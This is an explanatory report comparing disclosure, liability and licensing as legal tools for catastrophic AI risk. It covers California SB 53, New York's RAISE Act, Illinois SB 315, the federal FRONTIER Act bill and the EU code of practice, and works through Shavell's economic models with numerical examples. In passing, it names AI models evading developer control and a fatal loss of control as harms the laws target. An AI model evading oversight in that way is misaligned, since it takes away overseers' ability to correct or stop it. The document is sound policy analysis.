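# Disclosure, Liability and Licensing as Ways to Regulate Catastrophic AI Risk

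## Catastrophic AI risk and the three kinds of legal rule

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that a highly capable AI model will contribute to mass deaths or to destruction on the scale of a major disaster. In the United States, the law on this risk is very new and so far mostly state law. California enacted its statute in September 2025, New York and Illinois have followed, and members of Congress have written several competing drafts. Legislators can use three main kinds of rule. They can make developers disclose what they do about the risk (disclosure), make them pay for the harm they cause (liability), or forbid them to train or release a model without permission (licensing). All three are also used outside AI. Listed companies must publish their accounts, carmakers can be sued over faulty cars, and new medicines need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell them.

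### Frontier models and the harms in view

The statutes apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad body of data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. A company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer.

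SB 53 covers three kinds of conduct by an AI model. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), has almost exactly the same list, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds cyber weapons to the list and covers any help with weapons that is unavailable to the public, even if it is not expert-level.

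All four texts exclude information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Defamation by a chatbot or discrimination by a hiring tool is therefore left to other laws. Some legislators want broader coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from autumn 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also covers threats to critical infrastructure and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

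### Disclosure, liability and licensing

Disclosure, liability and licensing differ in when they take effect, who has to prove what, and what a developer faces if it falls short.

A disclosure law applies while the developer is still at work. The developer has to publish its safety framework (the document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk), describe new models on release and report serious incidents. In court, the government has to prove that the developer failed to produce a required report, made a false statement or broke a promise in its framework. The developer then pays a fine, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation, but the fine does not take the model off the market.

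Liability applies after somebody has suffered harm. The injured person sues and has to prove that the model caused the harm and, under ordinary negligence law, that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes the second requirement. The prospect of paying damages if it loses is supposed to make a developer careful beforehand. People disagree about how much the burden of proof matters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" for victims, because the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

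Under licensing, the developer needs an authority's approval before it trains or releases the model, and must persuade the authority to grant it. Going ahead without approval is an offence even if no one is harmed.

Suppose a company finishes a model in March. Its testers find that the model can give people real help in growing a dangerous virus. Engineers add a filter that blocks most requests for such help, and the company plans to release the model in May.

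Under a disclosure law, the company publishes a summary of the tests and releases the model in May as planned. If the summary hides what the testers found, the attorney general can sue. But if the summary is honest and the company has kept to its framework, nobody has broken the disclosure law, even if the filter is not good enough.

With liability alone, the company doesn't have to publish a document, and the release also goes ahead in May. In November an attacker gets past the filter, and 80 people die. Their families sue. They have to connect the deaths to the model's help. In a negligence case, they also have to show that a careful company would have built a better filter or delayed the release.

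Under a licence requirement, the company sends its test results to the authority and waits for approval. Officials may run their own tests. If the filter does not convince them, the company cannot release the model until a better filter does, and the attacker cannot use it in the meantime. Similar doubts could also lead officials to delay for months a model that would have caused no harm.

Statutes do not always keep to one type. From 1 January 2027, SB 315 bars the larger developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but is closer to registration, because the statement identifies the company, its offices and its principal owners, and the requirement does not depend on a finding that the model is safe.

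The main complaint against the disclosure statutes is that they don't require anyone to find that a model is safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an exception. It is a bill under which licensed private assessors would judge whether the very largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

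### Catastrophe in numbers

Each text uses numerical thresholds to separate catastrophe from lesser harm. The three state statutes use the same figures, and the federal bill reuses them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill on strict liability that any state legislature could adopt, sets different ones.

| Law or bill | Deaths and injuries | Property damage | How the harm adds up | Kinds of harm |
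|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In a single incident | Weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, escape from control |
| FRONTIER Act bill | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In a single incident | The same, with cyber weapons added |
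| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 or more dead, or 500 or more with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion | People: in one event or over any 12 months. Property: over any 12 months | Any harm that an AI model causes at this scale, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure |

These details affect which rules apply. The 80 deaths in the imagined attack meet the thresholds in the state statutes and the federal bill, but not the institute's. The families could therefore use the institute's strict liability rule only if the attack also, for example, injured 500 people or disrupted critical infrastructure. By contrast, a model that contributed to ten deaths a month in unconnected cases would pass the institute's threshold after a year, with 120 deaths, though no single incident would come near 50.

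More fundamentally, the numbers measure different things. The state laws define a catastrophic *risk*, which must be "foreseeable and material", because their duties apply before anything has gone wrong. The figure of 50 people therefore applies to a forecast, which the developer is the first to make. A company can argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, or that the likely toll was lower. The model bill defines a catastrophic *harm*, so a court applying it would count actual deaths.

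### Which developers the rules cover

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the usual first test. Caputo (2025) explains why it appeals to regulators. Officials can track the computing resources that companies buy. They can also use scaling laws, the observed links between compute and ability, to predict roughly what a new model will be able to do. And the burden falls on big companies that can bear it, not on users. But Caputo also thought the test was becoming less useful. It assumes that developers improve models by enlarging pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, and by early 2025 there was growing evidence that this approach was coming to an end.

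The statutes meet part of that objection by also counting the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They do not mention the computing that a finished model uses while it works through a problem.

The second test is revenue. In all three states, a frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, and carries heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's RAISE Act originally combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, before lawmakers adopted California's version.

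The proposed FRONTIER Act classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill would therefore treat a company that takes in $100 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI as large, while California does not. A laboratory that spends just as much but has no revenue yet escapes the heavier duties under both, which is odd if the aim is to reach whoever is building the most dangerous models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 set a revenue floor for every frontier developer. Under that draft, such a laboratory would not have counted as a frontier developer at all.

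The Future of Life Institute's bill has no revenue test. It puts the figure of 10^26 in square brackets, for each state to settle. The model must also be able to work in at least two domains of human thought and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. A developer would struggle to apply that last condition in advance, but a court could apply it more easily after the harm has occurred, because the harm itself is evidence of the capability.

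Any fixed threshold will become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

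Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover the large companies that develop AI, rather than AI models or their uses, the two targets usually debated.

Much of what the state laws already require suits a rule about companies better than a rule about models. Protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and managing the risks of a company's internal use of its models are jobs for an organisation, and neither depends on which model is on sale. A test based on the company should also keep working as training methods change, because a firm that spends billions on AI is easy to recognise whatever method it uses. However, such a test can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller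 companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act bill moves partway towards a company-based rule with its spending test, but it keeps 10^26 operations as the threshold for coverage.

### What is in force, what is coming and what is only proposed

Of the measures described here, only SB 53 fully binds developers today. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

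Two more statutes have been enacted but are not yet in effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same effective date, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as versions of one template, and the audit as the most notable Illinois addition.

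The remaining measures are proposals. The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill (H.R. 9925) that was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record. Most of it is disclosure law, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. The other two proposals are the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

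The federal bills matter to the states because federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, even when the state rule is stricter. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the Act targets. Generally applicable laws would survive, presumably including ordinary negligence law. An earlier draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

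Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the clause as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork is modest so far because the three statutes share a template, though their reporting deadlines and audits already differ. States also preempt their own cities' rules. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Something close to licensing may exist even without these bills. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

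## When paying for harm works better than asking permission first

A licensing authority has to judge a danger before anyone knows how things will turn out, while a court awards damages afterwards, when the facts are clearer. By then, however, people may have died and the company may be unable to pay for the harm. Steven Shavell, who did much of the economic work on this choice, identified four considerations that should decide it in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984): who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The article concluded that societies had on the whole chosen sensibly, using liability for ordinary accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health and the environment.

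A companion paper puts the argument into mathematics. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a party that spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)·h is as small as possible. A party that faces only the threat of a lawsuit makes a different sum as small as possible:

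x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that the victims sue, y is the value of the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and those assets. If a suit is certain and the party can pay in full, the two sums are equal, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the party takes too little care. Regulation in this model means a safety standard that a party must meet before proceeding, so it closely resembles licensing.

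### Whether the developer can pay

Suppose $3 billion of precautions would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion. The precautions would cost $3 billion and reduce expected harm by $6 billion, so they are worth taking.

A firm that can lose at most $100 billion will not take the precautions under strict liability, because they cost $3 billion and reduce its expected payment by only $0.6 billion, from $1 billion to $0.4 billion. If the harm occurred, the victims would bear the other $900 billion. The firm would need to have at least $500 billion to lose for the precautions to pay for themselves.

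Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes (a judgment-proof firm) may take too little care and may enter a business it should have stayed out of. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

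This problem is smaller under negligence law than under strict liability. A firm that took proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, while under strict liability the same care only makes a payment less likely. In the example, the precautions would save the firm its whole expected payment of $1 billion under a negligence rule. That is still too little to justify spending $3 billion, but the break-even point drops from $500 billion to $300 billion. The advantage depends on the court agreeing that the precautions were good enough.

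Frontier developers differ widely in how much they could pay in damages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, judged in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since their market values were in the trillions, but that most of the start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it if investors put in more money. Both companies' revenues were growing very fast, so judgments like this go out of date quickly.

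In theory, the owners of a company worth trillions would buy the precautions in the example. But the company's market value depends on its expected profits, so much of it could vanish in the days after a disaster, before any victim had collected a dollar. The prospect of that loss gives the owners a reason to be careful even without liability law, though this incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value. Limited ability to pay is therefore a reason to favor rules that apply beforehand, most clearly for smaller developers and for harms in the trillions. The main proposals for fixing this weakness in liability are punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

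### Whether the victims can sue

If the victims' chance of suing successfully is halved to 50%, precautions would reduce the expected liability of the firm with $100 billion to lose by only $0.3 billion. Even a firm rich enough to pay the whole $1 trillion would be affected. When a successful suit was certain, that firm spent $3 billion on precautions to save $6 billion in expected damages. At 50%, it would save only the $3 billion it spends, and at any lower chance it would rather run the risk.

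Shavell was thinking of harms such as lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes, and of harms spread across so many people that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. An AI catastrophe that killed dozens or thousands of people would differ in one respect, because the families would have strong reason to sue somebody.

Victims might not know whom to sue, however. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if an attacker uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Responsibility may also be split between the developer, a second company that fine-tuned the model, and the user. And judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair or bad for society. If they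 did so after an AI disaster, liability would be weakest for the most serious harms.

This consideration also favours rules set in advance. The developer's limited ability to pay is a stronger reason for them, because better records could improve victims' chances in court but would not increase the developer's assets.

### Who knows more about the risk

The case for liability is strongest when developers know more about their own risks than regulators do. A developer has tested its own model and knows where the safeguards are weak, while an official has to ask. In Shavell's economic model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each party is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The safer parties then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each party can choose its precautions based on what it knows about its own risk.

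Weil (2025), who helped design a liability bill in Rhode Island, applies a similar argument to AI in *The Case for AI Liability*. Weil observes that experts disagree about whether advanced AI poses an imminent threat to humanity or hardly any threat. An approval authority has to take a side in that dispute before it can act, but a court does not, because it sets damages by the injuries that plaintiffs have actually suffered. Weil adds that a company has little reason to keep investing in safety once it has approval, whereas the threat of damages lasts as long as the model is in use.

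The example can show how much an authority's mistake would cost society. Suppose the model is worth $20 billion to the company and its customers, before subtracting the cost of precautions and the expected harm. With precautions, society gains 20 − 3 − 4 = $13 billion. Without them, it gains 20 − 10 = $10 billion.

| Rule | What happens | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Liability; the firm can pay in full and a suit is certain | Release with precautions | $13 billion |
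| Liability; the firm can lose only $100 billion | Release without precautions | $10 billion |
| Approval; the authority judges the risk correctly | Release with precautions | $13 billion |
| Approval; the authority thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size | Release without precautions | $10 billion |
| Approval; the authority thinks the risk is five times its true size | No release | $0 |

In the last row, the authority expects $20 billion of harm even with the precautions, so it refuses permission. Society would have done better with liability, even if the firm could pay only a tenth of the damage. If the authority sometimes makes this mistake and otherwise judges correctly, it has to be right about 77% of the time to match that weak form of liability. An authority that underestimates the risk does no worse than weak liability in this example, but the public also has to pay for the authority.

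The result reverses if the pessimistic estimate is right. If the true risk is 5%, releasing the model without precautions would leave society $30 billion worse off. The authority would block the release. Under liability, the firm would expect to pay only $5 billion in damages, so it would go ahead if its own share of the benefits was larger than that.

The argument from knowledge also depends on developers judging their own risks well. Shavell extended the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not. Parties that underestimate the risk then take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a version of the winner's curse among AI companies, in which the companies most eager to release models may be those most optimistic about their own safety, even if that optimism is irrational.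 Fear of lawsuits could also discourage a company from investigating its risks, because a written record might later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

Applying a single standard to everyone is less of a problem for frontier AI than for ordinary accidents. No agency could inspect every garden tree that somebody wants to cut down, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an authority could in principle examine each one if it had staff able to do so. Developers know the most about their models, which still favours liability, but less than it first appears, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

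### What each system costs to run

Courts act only after harm has occurred, while a licensing authority has to examine harmless models along with dangerous ones. Shavell notes that if proper care removed a danger completely, a liability system would cost nothing to run, because no cases would arise. Shavell (2012) develops the point for negligence and adds that courts, which examine conduct only after an accident, should examine it in more detail than regulators do.

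Running costs also favour liability, though they are small compared with a $1 trillion disaster. In the example, a correct decision by the authority is worth $3 billion more than weak liability, enough to pay for a large agency. Delays to useful models probably cost more than running the agency.

Two of the four considerations therefore favour liability and two favour prior rules, but their relative weight varies by case. If a developer could pay for the harm and the victims could trace it, liability gives the developer good reason to act on what it knows. If a disaster would cost far more than the developer could pay, that knowledge is a much weaker argument for liability, because the developer has too little reason to act on it.

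### Using both at once

A government can combine liability with safety standards. Shavell's model also covers parties that must meet a standard and still pay for any harm they cause. In a numerical illustration, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the party, and the regulator cannot tell the parties apart. If the regulator used only a standard, the best one would require everyone to spend $86.12 on precautions. When parties are also liable, the best standard depends on how strong the threat of a lawsuit is.

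| Each party's assets | Chance of a suit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Parties that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those whose accidents would cost less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All |

Under the two stronger threats of liability, combining liability with a regulatory standard works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because fear of damages already makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires. Under the weakest threat, liability adds nothing because it doesn't lead anyone to exceed the standard.

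A firm with $100 billion facing a possible $1 trillion disaster closely resembles the parties in the bottom row. A large developer facing a possible $20 billion claim is closer to those in the top row. This suggests setting strict minimum rules for the worst dangers and relying more on liability for harms that developers can pay for.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that firms go bankrupt or avoid being sued. In their model, a firm has to guess what level of care a court will later consider adequate. The firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimise C(x) + R(x)·A(x), where C(x) is the cost of precautions, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that the court finds the precautions inadequate.

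A firm that is unsure how a court will judge its care may spend less on care because it could get away with too little. But it also has a reason to spend more, since a little extra care lowers its chance of having to pay for the whole accident. When the legal standard is very uncertain, a little extra care hardly changes the odds in court, so the incentive to spend less is stronger. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this uncertainty. Frontier AI looks like another because it has almost no case law.

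A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) made this argument in the *American Economic Review*, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed it in a comment.

For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should supplement regulation and cannot replace it. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence in court, so the threat of damages gives a company another reason to obey. Obeying the rule is normally only evidence of reasonable care, so the company can still be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, would sometimes let compliance end liability altogether, because courts make mistakes and unpredictable damages can discourage innovation that benefits many people besides the innovator.

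Disclosure can help both licensing and liability, because each depends on information that the developer holds. An authority that has seen the developer's test results is less likely to overestimate the risk fivefold, and victims who can obtain the same results have a better chance in court. If disclosure raised that chance from one half to certainty, a firm able to pay the full $1 trillion would go from breaking even on the precautions to gaining $3 billion. The firm with $100 billion would save $0.6 billion instead of $0.3 billion and would still refuse, because disclosure doesn't increase the amount it can pay. Disclosure also fails if the developer never looked for the danger, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document their risks.

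### When nobody is left to sue

Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would survive to sue and the chance of a suit, q, would be zero. The developer would expect to pay nothing whatever it did and however wealthy it was, so in Shavell's model it spends nothing on precautions. Shavell uses the case of q = 0 to prove that regulation works better than liability once lawsuits become unlikely enough.

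The formula doesn't include the deaths of the people who run the company. They have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, but their lives are a tiny part of the total loss, which includes about eight billion other people. Suppose the firm has 5,000 employees and counts only their lives, at $10 million each. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.4% would then be worth $0.3 billion to the firm, a tenth of what the precautions cost.

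Liability might still help prevent extinction indirectly. Trout argues that if lesser catastrophes and extinction are correlated, preventing lesser catastrophes should help prevent extinction. A developer that improves its control over its models for fear of a $20 billion lawsuit may also make a fatal loss of control less likely. But this works only where the same precaution reduces both risks, because a precaution that helps only against extinction doesn't reduce the damages the developer might have to pay.

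Prior approval doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue, but it requires an authority that can judge the risk. The regulator in Shavell's model knows how precautions change the odds of an accident and how much harm accidents cause on average. No authority knows this about extinction from AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. An overcautious regulator may block valuable models for years without ever finding out that they were safe, and one that wrongly approves a model that causes extinction will have no chance to correct the mistake. The regulator's penalties also have to take effect before the disaster, while officials can still stop the work, because a fine afterwards is as useless as an award of damages.

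## What disclosure laws require of developers

Disclosure laws supply some of the information that licensing authorities and courts need, but leave the decision to release a model with the company.

### One model under California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer's duties begin when training begins. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in October 2026 and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer from the first day and must already have a published safety framework, because the statute gives newly covered companies no grace period.

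The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics. It must cover the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies based on its tests, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and makes sure that staff follow the framework. The company also has to explain how it takes account of national and international standards, when it will update the framework, and how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

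The company must also comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise to run a certain test before release becomes a legal duty. It has to review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. This appears to let a company relax a threshold on 1 May, release a model under the relaxed threshold on 15 May, and tell the public about the change on 31 May.

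Training ends in March 2027, and the company's engineers start using the model to write code. The company does not have to publish a report yet, because a model counts as deployed only when outsiders can use it for something other than developing or evaluating it. But the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, unless it notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. If the company never releases the model, these summaries are the only regular reports that anyone outside the company receives.

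The company releases the model in May 2027 and must publish a transparency report by that day. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the part that outside evaluators played and the other steps it took under its framework. The report can be part of a system card or model card, the documents that developers commonly publish with a new model. A substantially modified version needs a new report, though the company's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial.

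A company that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from internal use.

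The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face the statute's civil penalties.

### How the other laws and bills differ

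New York nearly adopted a stricter kind of law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, and legislators negotiated a few stronger terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

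Some of those terms differ only slightly in wording from California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while California asks how it "approaches" them. More importantly, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could ask developers for more information without passing another statute. SB 53 gives California's officials no general power of this kind.

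Illinois's SB 315 repeats California's ten topics. It also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to compare models.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish a framework within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as large developers, whichever is later. It would restrict misleading statements less than California's law does, because it would prohibit only knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports. A developer that first releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could send the transparency report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and publish it later.

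The European Union requires developers to give far more information to the regulator and less to the public. Its AI Act sets the binding duties, which companies can meet by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety duties, which the European Commission says are relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

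A company that signs the code must settle its framework at least two weeks before release, then give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. By release day, the office should normally also have a detailed report on the model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The company has to publish summaries of both documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

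| Law, bill or code | Safety framework | Summaries of risk from internal use | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who routinely has access to unredacted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Ten topics | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | 15 days | Nobody outside the company |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts | 72 hours | Nobody outside the company |
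| Illinois SB 315 | The same ten topics, from 2028 | As in New York | 72 hours | The independent auditor, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Nine topics, with federal minimum requirements | Every three months, or on a schedule that the Under Secretary accepts | 72 hours | The independent auditor and the Under Secretary |
| EU code of practice | State of the art, with reasons for the company's risk limits | No separate summary; the model report describes how the company uses the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |

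All four American texts keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The European deadlines vary with the type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. If so, the strictest version of each duty will matter most. From January 2027, a company that sells the same model in California and New York will have to report an incident within 72 hours, even if California allows more time.

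### Developers write their own standards

Under all three state laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then penalise it for failing to keep to them. None of the laws defines how much risk is too much or names a test that a model must pass.

California considered a more prescriptive law before SB 53. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely in place before training it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to advise on policy. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). The report emphasised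 evidence-based policy, transparency, adverse event reporting and adaptable thresholds. SB 53 followed these recommendations, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

The main argument for starting with transparency is that the science is unsettled. If a legislature wrote today's best test into law, developers might have to keep running it after researchers found a better one. If developers explain their own methods instead, officials can compare them, learn which ones fail and later write rules based on better evidence. Even Samwald and colleagues, whose code is much more demanding, accept that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

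The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported inconsistently or in too little detail. Making publication compulsory changes little for the more careful companies and prevents any large developer from quietly abandoning its promises.

California, however, has no clear process for turning what officials learn into new rules. Its emergency office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027, but the only changes the statute directs officials to recommend are to its definitions of who and what it covers. Annual reports in New York, from 2028, and Illinois, from 2029, must include any recommended changes to the law itself. In all three states, the legislature would have to pass any changes to the law.

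A more basic objection is that a weak framework is easy to obey. Two companies with equally dangerous models could make very different promises. Company A might promise not to release a model that scores above 50% on a test of how well it helps untrained people grow a virus, while Company B promises only that senior staff will consider the results. If both models score 60% and both companies release them, Company A has broken the law, but Company B has complied as long as its senior staff considered the score.

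This gives companies a reason to promise less. Public criticism and New York's requirement that companies describe their procedures "in detail" both counter this incentive, but a company can describe a lax procedure in detail.

Regulators could respond by setting minimum contents for every framework. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements and would have to review them at least once a year. The requirements could include a measurable score above which the company will not release a model. Company B could still choose 95%, but everyone could see that it had. A stricter rule could fix the score at 50% for all companies, which would turn the disclosure law into a safety standard.

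The bill doesn't make clear how much the Under Secretary's regulations could require of developers. The regulations must address each of the bill's nine topics, which mostly concern the developer's procedures rather than how safe the model has to be. The list has no separate entry for applying safeguards, though it requires developers to review how well their safeguards work.

The EU code takes a middle course, letting a company set its own limit on risk but requiring it to defend that limit to a regulator who can see the evidence. For most risks, the company has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must justify what level of risk it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Company B's promise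 to consider the results would not meet these requirements.

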